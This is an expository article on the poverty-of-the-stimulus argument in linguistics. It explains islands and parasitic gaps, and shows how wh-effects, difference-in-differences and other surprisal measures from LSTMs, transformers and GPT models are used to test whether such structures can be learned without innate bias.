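# Testing the Poverty-of-the-Stimulus Argument with Language Model Surprisal

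## The argument, the grammar it concerns, and the models used to test it

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument in linguistics is that speakers have grammatical knowledge of their first language that the language they heard as children does not justify, so children must bring innate biases to learning it. Noam Chomsky made versions of this argument from the 1950s on, and its name dates from a book he published in 1980. Linguists call the view it supports nativism. Empiricists think that general-purpose learning is enough, because the language around a child is richer than it seems. Since about 2018, researchers have also sought evidence by training language models, which are programs that predict the next word of a text, and checking which grammatical patterns they learn without any grammar built in.

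Humans plainly have some predisposition to learn language that frogs and spiders lack, and even critics of the argument, such as Pullum and Scholz (2002) in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, accept this. The dispute is over whether the predisposition includes specific facts about how human languages work, which these critics question.

### The premises

Writers on the subject have stated the argument in many ways. Pullum and Scholz counted thirteen separate claims that authors mix and match: that children learn fast, that nobody rewards them for it, that they hear slips of the tongue, and so on. A version with a clear logical structure comes from Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, who blended two earlier statements, one of them by Laurence and Margolis (2001), in *The Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. In paraphrase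 it runs:

1. Children acquire their language either with learning methods that would serve in any domain or with methods strongly biased towards language.
2. The sentences children hear fit infinitely many different generalisations.
3. Children nonetheless arrive, consistently, at the generalisations of the language around them.
4. No domain-general learning method favours the right generalisations over the wrong ones.
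5. Children therefore learn with a strong language-specific bias.

Premise 4 is the one that a trained model can test. If even one learner with no language-specific bias acquires the right generalisation, the premise is false and the conclusion no longer follows. No number of failures can prove the premise, however, because it covers every possible domain-general learner, and an untested one might succeed. Wilcox and colleagues caution that a model's success does not show that children learn the structure from their input, and that its failure does not show that the structure is unlearnable.

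The premise also doesn't specify the amount of data. A learner that needs a hundred lifetimes of text to find the right generalisation is a weak counterexample to a claim about children. In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, the linguists Lan, Chemla and Katzir include the data in their version of the argument. They compare humans with a linguistically neutral learner, one with no built-in preference for the patterns found in human languages. If humans reliably acquire knowledge that neutral learners given similar data do not, then humans are not neutral. They leave open whether the human bias is specific to language or also serves other kinds of thinking, so their conclusion is weaker than step 5 above.

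English yes/no questions are the standard illustration. The statement "The boy who is singing can dance" has two auxiliary verbs, "is" and "can", and the matching question is "Can the boy who is singing dance?" If a child has heard only short questions such as "Can the boy dance?", two rules fit the data. The correct English rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause to the front. The other rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which turns the longer statement into "Is the boy who singing can dance?" Only sentences in which another auxiliary comes before the main one can distinguish the two rules. More generally, Pearl (2021) considers the stimulus poor when the child's data leave an ambiguity that the data alone cannot resolve.

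Considering only two rules understates the learner's task. *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* (Legate and Yang, 2002) lists others that fit the short questions equally well, such as moving the last auxiliary or moving the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. A learner with no expectations would have to rule out all of them.

Children do seem to get this right. In *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, Crain and Nakayama (1987) tested children aged between three and nearly six by giving them instructions such as to ask Jabba whether "the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". According to Legate and Yang's summary, none of the children made the error that the first-auxiliary rule predicts. Premise 3 would be hard to defend without an experiment of this kind because, as Pullum and Scholz observe, if the decisive sentences are as rare as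 nativists believe, adults who had learned the wrong rule could go unnoticed.

### Fillers, gaps and islands

Much of the work with language models concerns a different part of grammar. In "I know who you talked with ___ yesterday", the word "who" comes near the front, but a listener understands it as the object of "with". Linguists call the displaced word the filler, the empty position (marked here with underscores) the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. Roughly speaking, neither the filler nor the gap can occur without the other. Both "I know who you talked with Mary yesterday", which has a filler but no gap, and "I know that you talked with ___ yesterday", which has a gap but no filler, are ungrammatical.

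A filler and its gap can be far apart. "I know what the guide said his friend saw the lion devour ___" is fine, although two clause boundaries lie between "what" and its gap, and in principle there is no limit to the distance. Yet some parts of a sentence cannot contain a gap, however near the filler is. The linguist John Robert Ross described these parts in 1967 and named them islands. English has about a dozen kinds. Wilcox and colleagues tested seven, and the examples below follow theirs.

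| Island: no gap inside ... | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Adjunct: an added clause, here one with "after" | I know what the librarian placed ___ on the shelf. | I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed ___ on the shelf. |
| Complex noun phrase: a noun with a clause attached | I know what the actress bought ___ yesterday. | I know what the actress bought the painting that depicted ___ yesterday. |
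| Coordination: one half of a pair joined by "and" | I know what the man bought ___ at the antique shop. | I know what the man bought the painting and ___ at the antique shop. |
| Left branch: a modifier before its noun | I know how expensive a car you bought ___ last week. | I know how expensive you bought ___ car last week. |
| Subject: a phrase attached to the subject | I know what ___ fetched a high price. | I know who the painting by ___ fetched a high price. |
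| Sentential subject: a clause serving as subject | I know who the seniors defeated ___ last week. | I know who for the seniors to defeat ___ will be trivial. |
| Wh-island: a clause opened by a word like "whether" | I know who Alex said your friend insulted ___ yesterday. | I know who Alex said whether your friend insulted ___ yesterday. |

The list of islands looks arbitrary, which is a large part of its appeal to nativists. Much the same structures are islands in many unrelated languages, and children within a community settle on the same set. *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick et al., 2011), which Chomsky co-wrote, describes a central goal of the field as finding such invariant properties and what they reveal about the learner's own contribution.

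Islands have exceptions, and the exceptions matter a great deal to the debate over language models. A gap inside an island sometimes becomes acceptable because the sentence has a second gap elsewhere. Linguists call the rescued gap a parasitic gap:

- Grammatical: "I know who John's talking to ___ is going to annoy ___ soon."
- Ungrammatical: "I know who John's talking to ___ is going to annoy you soon."

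The phrase "John's talking to ___" is the subject of its clause, and subjects are islands. In the grammatical version, a second gap after "annoy" makes the gap in the subject acceptable. If "you" fills the second gap, the gap in the subject is no longer acceptable. A second gap does not repair every island violation, so a learner cannot simply conclude that two gaps are always better than one.

Coordination has a comparable exception, across-the-board movement, in which extraction is acceptable because every part of the coordination contains a gap:

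- Grammatical: "I know who John met ___ recently and is going to annoy ___ soon."
- Ungrammatical: "I know who John met ___ recently and is going to annoy you soon."

The two sentences in each pair are identical up to and including the word "annoy", and the next word determines whether the sentence is grammatical. This makes the pairs convenient for testing a program that predicts the next word.

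### Why these are hard cases

Adults seldom tell children that a sentence is ungrammatical, and nobody explains to a three-year-old that a noun phrase cannot be moved out of an adjunct clause. Children also cannot assume that every sentence they have not heard is ungrammatical, because they have not heard most of the grammatical sentences of English either.

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) describes two distinctions researchers use to classify the possible evidence. Positive evidence shows which forms are grammatical, and negative evidence shows which are not. Direct evidence consists of examples of the construction being learned, while indirect evidence consists of examples of related constructions. For a child learning yes/no questions, "Can the boy who is singing dance?" is direct positive evidence. "I like the boy who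 is singing" is indirect evidence because it isn't a question but shows that "the boy who is singing" forms a unit, just as "the boy" does. On the nativist account, direct negative evidence is missing, direct positive evidence is scarce, and the remaining indirect evidence fits too many hypotheses.

Pullum and Scholz think that this account treats two separate problems as one. They use "stimulus absence" for the problem of learning that something is forbidden when nobody says so. They reserve "stimulus poverty" for the problem of learning what the language allows when examples exist but are too rare for any particular child to count on hearing them. A bare island constraint is therefore a case of absence. Parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement look more like cases of poverty, since the child must learn that the extra gap makes the sentence acceptable, and could in principle learn this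 from examples.

They also suspect that linguists create part of the puzzle about absence by assuming that children begin with a broad rule for moving words like "who" and must then learn where it stops applying. A child who extends each construction only as far as the examples go would have nothing to unlearn. Real learners may not be this cautious, and a cautious learner would still have to learn the rare constructions that are allowed.

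Even ordinary filler-gap sentences are uncommon. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of coordination islands in transformer language models, cites their rarity in explaining why linguists have treated islands as the textbook example of the poverty of the stimulus.

### The trouble with counting sentences

The argument depends on what children hear, but for a long time hardly anyone checked. Chomsky maintained that a person could go a lifetime without encountering a question that distinguishes the two rules for auxiliaries, and textbooks repeated the claim. Pullum and Scholz searched a corpus of the *Wall Street Journal* and found a decisive example in the fifteenth question they read: "How fundamental are the changes these events portend?" They estimated that at least about 1 percent of questions are decisive. They then calculated how many a child in a family on welfare would hear by the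 age of three, since this was the least talked-to group in a well-known study by the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley. Such a child hears about 10 million words by that age. At four words per utterance, that makes 2.5 million utterances, of which some 750,000 are questions, and 7,500 of those would be decisive.

Newspapers are not written for toddlers, so Legate and Yang replied with counts of speech addressed to young children. All the recorded conversations of a child called Nina contained 46,499 sentences, of which 20,651 were questions. Fourteen of the questions were decisive. All fourteen were like "Where's the other dolly that was in here?", and none was a yes/no question of Chomsky's type. The recordings of another child, Adam, contained 8,889 questions. Four were decisive, and again none of the four was a yes/no question.

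To judge whether this is enough, Legate and Yang looked for another fact that children master at about the same age. English-speaking children stop dropping the subjects of their sentences at around three. They are thought to learn this from sentences with an empty "there", such as "there is a problem", which make up about 1.2 percent of what adults say to them. Nina's fourteen cases make up 0.03 percent of the sentences adults said to her, one-fortieth of that share. Legate and Yang concluded that the evidence is insufficient and that the argument stands.

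Their count is clearly the better measure of frequency in speech to children, but it did not settle the matter. At Nina's rate, the 750,000 questions in Pullum and Scholz's calculation would still include about 500 decisive ones heard by the child on welfare by the age of three. The 1.2 percent yardstick can show whether 500 is enough only if the two learning problems are equally hard and learners use only the sentences on the researcher's list.

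There was already reason to doubt the last assumption. In *A Connectionist Investigation of Linguistic Arguments from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lewis and Elman (2001) trained a small neural network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. They matched the mix of sentence types to recordings of speech to children, but made sure that no question in the training text had a relative clause, such as "who is smoking", in its subject. The training text therefore contained no decisive evidence by Legate and Yang's standard. Given "is the boy", the trained network still predicted "who" as a possible next word, then "is", then a word like "smoking". Its prediction error was large at "smoking" in the ungrammatical "is the boy who smoking". The network had seen noun phrases with relative clauses in other positions and generalized from them. An artificial grammar with a small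 vocabulary is very different from English, but the experiment shows how counting only direct evidence can underestimate the evidence available to a learner. Reali and Christiansen made a related argument in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, where they found that actual speech to children contains indirect statistical cues to the correct form of the question.

Counting examples can also overstate the evidence available to a learner. Lan and colleagues point out that a researcher may find several instances of the right construction and conclude that children hear enough evidence to learn it, when a general-purpose learner would dismiss so few sentences as noise. Children do hear many slips and false starts. Researchers can't tell from a count alone whether they are overestimating or underestimating the evidence without a learner that can take in the whole corpus.

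### The ideal test and the available models

Lan and colleagues propose that a proper test would use a learner that is able to represent the grammar in question and visibly not biased in its favour. Researchers would train this learner on a corpus like the language a child hears in its first few years, then inspect what it had acquired. One candidate learner would be an algorithm that searches for programs, say in Python, that accept the sentences of a language and reject everything else. A Python program can easily express an island constraint, nothing about Python favours island constraints over other rules, and a researcher could read the program line by line.

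Nobody can run this test at present, because algorithms that search for programs can handle only very small corpora. The learners that can handle millions of sentences are language models trained to predict the next word. Such a model reads a stretch of text and assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In a neural network, training starts from random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the probability of the word that actually comes next. The training text doesn't mark which words are nouns, where the gaps are, or which sentences are ungrammatical.

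The simplest language models are n-gram models, which use counts of short word sequences to estimate the next word from the few words just before it. Wilcox and colleagues used a 5-gram model as a baseline. In "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", this model predicts the word after "annoy" from only "is going to annoy", so it cannot take the filler "who" into account.

Recurrent neural networks read a sentence one word at a time, updating a list of numbers that summarizes the sentence so far. Lewis and Elman's network was an early example. Simple versions lose information about earlier words over long stretches. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds learned controls over what to keep and what to discard, and it maintains links between distant words much better.

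Transformers, the design behind the GPT models and most of their successors, connect each word directly to all the words before it instead of keeping a running summary. Training determines how much each connection counts towards the prediction. A transformer can therefore use a filler twenty words back as directly as the previous word.

Wilcox and colleagues regard both kinds of network as domain-general, because the same designs work on handwriting or stock prices, and as weakly biased, because they start from random numbers and treat all their input alike. But Lan and colleagues say current networks do not fully meet any part of the ideal test. Their biases are poorly understood, their training text differs from what children hear, and nobody can read a rule directly from their internal numbers. Researchers therefore have to infer what a model has learned from the probabilities it gives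 to carefully matched sentences. They usually report these as surprisal, a score that rises as a word becomes less probable.

To compare a model's training text with a child's experience, researchers in this debate usually assume, based on Hart and Risley's work, that a child hears about 30,000 words a day, or roughly 11 million a year. Lan and colleagues apply that rate to the models they test. The conversion is rough because the training text sizes are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

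| Model | Training text | Tokens | Equivalent at 11 million words a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES LSTM and transformer | Transcribed speech to children | 8.6 million | 10 months |
| Wikipedia LSTM and transformer | English Wikipedia | 90 million | 8 years |
| GPT-2 | Internet text | 8 billion | 730 years |
| GPT-3 | Very large text collection | 114 billion | 10,300 years |
| GPT-J | Very large text collection | 402 billion | 36,540 years |

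The rate of 11 million words a year is high for many children. Pullum and Scholz give Hart and Risley's totals by the age of three as 30 million words in a professional household, 20 million in a working-class one and 10 million in a family on welfare. Only the professional household comes near 11 million a year. Later estimates also vary widely, and the studies that Yang and colleagues collect put a child's total by the age of five anywhere from 6 to 60 million words. The Wikipedia corpus equals eight years of input at 11 million words a year, but the child in the family on welfare would need about twenty-seven years to hear that many words.

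## What surprisal can and cannot show about grammatical knowledge

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives it in its context:

surprisal(word | context) = −log₂ P(word | context)

The logarithm is to base 2, so surprisal is measured in bits. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits, and each further bit halves the probability. Surprisal ranges from 0 bits for a word that is certain to come next to infinity for an impossible one. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the surprisal of a phrase is the sum of the surprisals of its words, and the ratio of two probabilities becomes a difference between two surprisals.

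### The two-by-two design

Wilcox and colleagues test whether a model has learned that fillers and gaps require each other. They use sets of four sentences: one with both a filler and a gap, one with only a filler, one with only a gap, and one with neither.

| | Gap | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | I know what the lion devoured ___ yesterday. | Ungrammatical: I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday. |
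| No filler | Ungrammatical: I know that the lion devoured ___ yesterday. | I know that the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday. |

The model sees the sentences without the underscores. In the gap column, "yesterday" is the first sign that "devoured" has no object. In the other column, "the gazelle" shows that the object position is filled. These words are the critical regions, where researchers compare surprisal across sentences. Within each column, the critical region stays the same and only the earlier context changes, from "what" to "that".

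The wh-effect is the surprisal of the critical region after "what" minus its surprisal after "that". In sentences with a gap it should be negative, because "what" makes a missing object less surprising. In sentences without one it should be positive, because "what" leads a reader to expect a gap where "the gazelle" appears. The verb must require an object, which "ate" does not. "I know that the lion ate yesterday" is grammatical, so a model that assigned low surprisal to "yesterday" would not be making a mistake.

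Of the two effects, the one in the gap column is better evidence. After "I know that the lion devoured", the word "yesterday" immediately makes the sentence ungrammatical. After "I know what the lion devoured", the words "the gazelle" make the sentence ungrammatical only if no gap follows, and one still could, as in "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle with". Wilcox and colleagues therefore count a strong wh-effect in the no-gap column as evidence that a model has learned the rule, but they do not count a missing one as proof that it has failed to.

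One set of four sentences proves little, since a model might get it right by luck. *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, by Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, describes test suites of 20 to 40 such sets, which have the same structure but different vocabulary. A model that assigned probabilities at random would get each prediction right about half the time. In a suite built on sentences like "I remember what the nurse should administer ___ to the patient", GPT-2 got the gap prediction right in 95.8 percent of sets and the no-gap prediction in all of them.

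Such percentages ignore the size of the difference. A model that gave the ungrammatical continuation a probability of 0.4999 and the grammatical one 0.5001 would count as correct. For this reason, Wilcox and colleagues analyse the wh-effects themselves in their study of islands and test statistically whether a filler and a gap together lower surprisal by more than their separate effects combined.

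The same measure works for islands, but the prediction is reversed. A filler outside an island cannot belong to a gap inside it, so "what" and "that" should make no difference there, and both wh-effects should be close to zero. This test alone is too easy to pass, because a 5-gram model whose context no longer includes the filler would also have a wh-effect of zero. Wilcox and colleagues therefore also compare each island with a matched sentence that has no island, where the filler should matter.

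Some constructions don't fit the design. In "I know who the nurse admitted ___ after she inspected ___ yesterday", the first gap satisfies the filler, so the sentence is grammatical whether the second position holds a gap or a noun phrase, and there is no ungrammatical no-gap sentence to compare. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues instead varied whether the first gap was present. The filler should lower surprisal at "yesterday" when there is a gap after "admitted", and make no difference when "the patient" fills that position.

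### From a word to a gap

The wh-effect compares probabilities for a word, while the grammatical rule concerns a gap, which is silent. An appendix by Wilcox and colleagues sets out the assumptions that connect the two. Since subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing, the wh-effect in the gap column is a log probability ratio with a minus sign:

wh-effect = −log₂ [ P(yesterday | what ...) / P(yesterday | that ...) ]

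An effect of −4 bits means that "yesterday" is sixteen times as probable after "what" as after "that". The next step splits the probability of the word according to whether there is a gap:

P(yesterday | context) = P(yesterday | gap, context) × P(gap | context) + P(yesterday | no gap, context) × P(no gap | context)

The first assumption is that "yesterday" cannot come directly after "devoured" unless there is a gap. This makes the second product zero. The other assumption is that, once there is a gap, "yesterday" is equally likely whether the sentence began with "what" or "that". The factor P(yesterday | gap, context) is then the same in both contexts and cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

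P(yesterday | what ...) / P(yesterday | that ...) ≈ P(gap | what ...) / P(gap | that ...)

To illustrate the cancellation with invented numbers, suppose that a model gives a gap after "devoured" a probability of 0.6 when the sentence has "what" and 0.01 when it has "that". Suppose also that "yesterday" follows a gap with probability 0.02. Then "yesterday" has a probability of 0.012 in the first context and 0.0002 in the second, so the ratio is 60 and the wh-effect is −5.9 bits. If the rarer word "ravenously" followed a gap with probability 0.0001, both probabilities would be 200 times smaller, but the ratio would still be 60.

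The wh-effect also depends on the verb. If the verb were "ate", "yesterday" might be just as likely without a gap as with one. Its probability would then be 0.02 in both contexts, and the wh-effect would be zero, even though the model predicted gaps exactly as before.

For "the gazelle", the same reasoning gives a wh-effect of only +1.3 bits, because the probability of no gap is 0.4 with a filler and 0.99 without one. Wilcox and colleagues also found smaller effects without a gap than with one. A filler creates an expectation of a gap somewhere, but the gap need not come after this verb. A gap without a filler should have a probability near zero, so a model closer to human knowledge should have a larger effect in the gap column, though not necessarily in the no-gap column.

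### Two criteria for success

In the sentences with "devoured", researchers compare one word in two contexts. They can also compare two words in one context, as Lan and colleagues do with parasitic gaps. After "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy", the grammatical continuation is "soon" and the ungrammatical one is "you". We can call the surprisal of "you" minus the surprisal of "soon" the gap preference. It equals log₂ [ P(soon) / P(you) ] and is positive when "soon" is more likely than "you".

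Lan and colleagues use two criteria. Direct preference requires the gap preference after a filler to be above zero, which means the model gives the grammatical continuation the higher probability. Difference-in-differences requires the gap preference to be higher with a filler than without one, even if it is below zero. Their version without a filler begins "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy", which can continue grammatically with "you" but not with "soon".

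Subtracting the second gap preference from the first gives:

difference-in-differences = log₂ [ (P(soon | filler) / P(you | filler)) ÷ (P(soon | no filler) / P(you | no filler)) ]

Each bracketed fraction is the odds of "soon" against "you", so the whole expression is a log odds ratio that measures how far the filler shifts the odds towards the gap. It also equals the wh-effect on "you" minus the wh-effect on "soon", so it combines both columns of the two-by-two design. In the invented lion example, it is 1.3 + 5.9 = 7.2 bits.

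"You" is a common word, and "annoy you" is a common phrase. Suppose this makes "you" fifty times more likely than it would otherwise be, with or without a filler. The factor of fifty then appears in both odds and cancels. In the direct comparison it appears only once, so the model's knowledge of gaps has to outweigh it.

The next table gives an invented example, with surprisals in bits and rounded.

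| Context | P(soon) | P(you) | Surprisal of "soon" | Surprisal of "you" | Gap preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.64 | 3.64 | −3.00 |
| No filler | 0.001 | 0.16 | 9.97 | 2.64 | −7.32 |

This model fails the direct preference test. Even after the filler, it makes the ungrammatical "you" eight times as probable as "soon", a gap preference of −3 bits. It passes the difference-in-differences test with −3.00 − (−7.32) = +4.32 bits, because the filler makes "soon" ten times as likely and "you" half as likely, which multiplies the odds of "soon" over "you" by twenty.

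A model can also pass the direct test and fail the other. If "soon" had a probability of 0.02 and "you" 0.01 in both contexts, the direct preference would be +1 bit, which counts as a success, even though the filler had no influence. Lan and colleagues note that a model might simply prefer "annoy soon" to "annoy you".

So a model can pass or fail the direct criterion because of how common a word is. Difference-in-differences removes this problem but supports a weaker claim, since a model can satisfy it while still predicting the ungrammatical word most of the time. The choice of criterion matters a great deal, because most of the models Lan and colleagues tested do much better by difference-in-differences.

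Lan and colleagues count any margin, however small, as a success under both criteria. They chose this lenient standard deliberately, because they doubt that the models have learned the rule, and failing an easy test is more telling than failing a hard one. The size of the margin matters more for someone arguing that a model has succeeded. If a model treated gaps without fillers as close to impossible, a filler would multiply the odds by far more than twenty.

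The cancellation is also less exact for parasitic gaps than for the lion example. The sentence without a filler must have a name, "Mary", where the sentence with a filler has its first gap, so the two contexts differ in two places. If mentioning Mary changes the odds of "you" against "soon" for some reason unrelated to gaps, that change stays in the result.

### Probability and grammaticality

Surprisal tests assume that probabilities can reveal something about grammar, which Chomsky denied in 1957. He compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is meaningless but grammatical, with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". He argued that because presumably nobody had ever said either one, a statistical model of English would have to reject both on the same grounds, even though any speaker can tell them apart. He added that a ranking of word sequences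 by their statistical closeness to English would have grammatical and ungrammatical ones mixed throughout.

Wilcox and colleagues accept that the first claim held for every language model of 1957, but show that it is now false. Their LSTM trained on Wikipedia gives "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" a total surprisal of 78 bits and the reversed version 100, which makes the grammatical sentence about four million times as probable. However, the sentence is famous and may well have been in the training text. For a pair that was certainly new, "Round excitement painted seven attitudes" and "Painted attitudes excitement round seven", the totals are 87 and 88 bits. The difference is still in the right direction, but it makes the grammatical sentence only about twice as probable.

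Chomsky's point about ranking still stands. The same model gives "Snails died the old" 59 bits and "The ancient crustaceans expired" 70, so the ungrammatical string is about two thousand times as probable as the grammatical one. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to the rare words in the second sentence. Length also raises surprisal, because each additional word adds to the total. Grammatical sentences have no maximum length, so any probability threshold for grammaticality would exclude infinitely many of them.

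Probability is also an imperfect guide to grammaticality in ordinary sentences. Lan and colleagues give "splat" as a grammatical but improbable way to continue "John would like to eat a freshly made". People also sometimes say or write the ungrammatical "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", because the singular "cabinet" is right next to the verb. Speakers make this error, which linguists call agreement attraction, less often when they have time to think, which suggests that they know the rule but have trouble applying it. Lan and colleagues see no such distinction between knowing and applying a rule in a neural network, and regard a preference for "is" as faulty knowledge. But a model that learns to predict what people write ought to predict their errors as well, so some of the probability it gives to "is" may accurately reflect how often people make this one.

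Wilcox and colleagues address these problems by measuring the same words in different contexts, so that length and vocabulary are equal. For agreement, they compare the surprisal of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" with its surprisal after "The key to the cabinets", where it is ungrammatical. The local word sequence favours the ungrammatical version, since "cabinets are" is much more common than "cabinet are". If "are" nonetheless has lower surprisal in the grammatical version, the model must be using the more distant noun. Wilcox and colleagues conclude only that the model's predictions are consistent with the generalisation English speakers make, not that the model understands the other version to be ungrammatical.

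*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) later gave a formal account of why this works. It assumes that a writer starts with a message and usually expresses it grammatically, but sometimes makes an error. The probability of a sentence therefore depends on how common its message is and how many errors the writer would have to make to express it in those words.

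Let P(m) be the probability of a message, ε the small chance of an error, and K the number of different errors available. On their assumptions, the grammatical sentence for the message has a probability of about P(m) × (1 − ε), and a particular ungrammatical version one error away has a probability of about P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε/K. Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε. P(m) cancels, much as the frequency of "yesterday" did, so the ratio depends only on the error. This justifies using minimal pairs, in which a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence differ in one respect.

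If two sentences express different messages, the probabilities of those messages don't cancel when we compare the sentences' surprisal. GPT-2 assigns higher surprisal to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People write about one moon far more often than about several, and this outweighs the effect of the missing "s". Similarly, "He went to the store herself" might be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", since few sentences are about people called Cordelia. Hu and colleagues would not count either result against a model.

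Leivada and colleagues argued in 2024 that people can judge a sentence without seeing the other sentence in its minimal pair, so a model that needs the comparison already differs from humans. They also argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, a threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues reply that a model that estimates sentence probabilities reasonably accurately should have no such threshold, because the messages that sentences convey vary so much in probability. They tested this and other predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they predicted, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were unpaired. Within pairs, the difference in a model's log probabilities correlated with the difference in human acceptability ratings.

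The reply answers the demand for a threshold well, but it leaves open whether a model has any notion of grammaticality separate from probability. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, think this is still unknown. They use minimal pairs anyway, in areas where they judge that the grammatical sentence is also clearly more likely. On this approach, the model need not have the rule, and its probabilities serve as a rough estimate of how much information about the rule the training text contains.

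The analysis of Hu and colleagues also shows a weakness in comparing "soon" and "you" directly. In a strict minimal pair, both strings express the same message, but one contains an error. "Annoy you soon" mentions the person addressed and "annoy soon" does not, so the messages differ and the messages' probabilities do not cancel. Difference-in-differences helps here for the same reason it helps with word frequency.

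### Passing for the wrong reason

A model may pass a carefully matched test without using the grammatical rule. Kodner and Gupta (2020) and Vázquez Martínez and colleagues (2023) showed that plainly inadequate models can pass existing benchmarks of minimal pairs, and Lan and colleagues cite both papers as a warning.

Suppose a test compares "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated" with "The painting that the artist deteriorated painted". A model that knows only which words tend to occur next to each other would pass, because "artist painted" is a likelier sequence than "artist deteriorated". Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues guard against this by inserting a clause, as in "The painting that the artist who lived long ago painted deteriorated". The word before "painted" is now "ago", so the model has to connect the verb with a noun five words back. However, a model could still pass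 by using a shortcut that the test designers haven't thought of.

A model could also pass the difference-in-differences test through a shortcut, without representing a gap. It could learn that "who" makes "soon" more likely and "you" less likely anywhere later in the sentence, and that "that" has the opposite effect. The calculation cancels any effect a word has regardless of the filler, but these associations depend on the filler, so they can produce the same result as grammatical knowledge. Lan and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote and set it aside.

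Islands help rule out the possibility that a wh-effect is only an association between two words. If "who" raised the probability of "soon" everywhere, it would do so inside an island too, where there should be no wh-effect. A model that shows the effect outside islands but not inside them must be doing something subtler. Varying the vocabulary also helps rule out word associations. Neither precaution identifies the mechanism that produces the probabilities. To identify it, researchers have to intervene on the model's internal states.

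A model can also fail the test despite having some sensitivity to fillers. A strong tendency to predict an object after "annoy" could hide that sensitivity, so Lan and colleagues added the second criterion.

### Whole sentences and critical regions

Some researchers add up surprisal over the entire sentence instead of measuring it at one region, which can reverse the result. Suppose that, after the filler, the invented model from the table gives "soon" 6.64 bits and the full stop 1 bit in the grammatical sentence, for a total of 7.64. The ungrammatical sentence continues with "you" at 3.64 bits, "soon" at 4 and the full stop at 1, for a total of 8.64. The ungrammatical sentence has lower surprisal by 3 bits at the critical region, but the grammatical one has lower surprisal by 1 bit over the whole sentence, partly because it is a word shorter.

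When the change comes early in the sentence, the total surprisal also includes the surprisal of the changed word. "That" is much more common than "what" after "I know", so the filler "what" raises the total for a reason unrelated to the gap.

In 2018 Chowdhury and Zamparelli compared whole-sentence probabilities from a recurrent network. As expected, questions that violated an island, like "What did you see the lion that caught?", were less probable than statements like "You saw the lion that caught the gazelle." But yes/no questions like "Did you see the lion that caught the gazelle?" fell between the two, although they have no filler and cannot violate an island. Chowdhury and Zamparelli concluded that the network's probabilities reflected accumulated complexity and word position instead of a rule. Wilcox and colleagues consider this conclusion too hasty. The network might have learned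 islands correctly but also learned something else, perhaps wrong, about yes/no questions, and a whole-sentence probability cannot separate the two. The original result still shows that a low probability for an island violation is not by itself evidence of an island constraint.

### Asking the model instead

Hu and colleagues argue that asking a chat model whether a sentence is grammatical, instead of measuring surprisal, systematically underestimates what the model has learned. To answer correctly, the model must have learned what "grammatical" means and how to answer questions truthfully, as well as the grammar itself. They imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical", which could have learned exactly the same structures but would be unable to answer.

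Ziv and colleagues, who are far more sceptical about what models know, also distrust prompting. They point out that it roughly amounts to comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after a question, and that the result depends on the wording and the chat interface. They know of no reason to think the answer draws on an internal notion of correctness.

Prompting may also overstate a model's grammatical knowledge. English speakers accept "Who did you say loves Sue?" and reject "Who did you say that loves Sue?" Recent versions of ChatGPT appear to handle this contrast, but Ziv and colleagues note that the models' training text may include academic papers that discuss it explicitly. A child learning English has no access to the linguistics literature, and a model trained on it can give the right answer without having generalised from ordinary sentences. Training on such papers could also affect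 word probabilities, so using surprisal reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Surprisal and human reading

Psycholinguists also use surprisal to explain why some words take people longer to read. They propose that reading time increases in proportion to a word's surprisal. A good deal of evidence from ordinary text supports this, though some researchers dispute that the relation between reading time and a word's probability is logarithmic.

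The wh-effect originated in the 1980s, when Crain and Stowe found that readers slow down at a noun phrase where a filler had led them to expect a gap. Stowe found no such slowdown inside complex noun phrases, which are islands. The no-gap wh-effect is the equivalent measurement in a language model. The gap wh-effect had no human counterpart when Wilcox and colleagues introduced it, and they did not test it on people.

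Sentences that mislead readers show how much the theory can explain. In "The woman brought a sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet", most people take "brought" as the main verb and are surprised by "tripped". The sentence is grammatical because "brought" here means "who was brought". Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues compared GPT-2's surprisal with human reading times and found that both peaked at "tripped". Both were still slightly elevated there when "given" replaced "brought", even though "The woman given a sandwich" shouldn't mislead anyone.

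Surprisal predicts much too small a delay at words like "tripped" when the number of milliseconds per bit is estimated from ordinary text. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) reached this conclusion in *Single-stage prediction models do not explain the magnitude of syntactic disambiguation difficulty*. Readers often reread after such a word, and surprisal does not account for the additional rereading.

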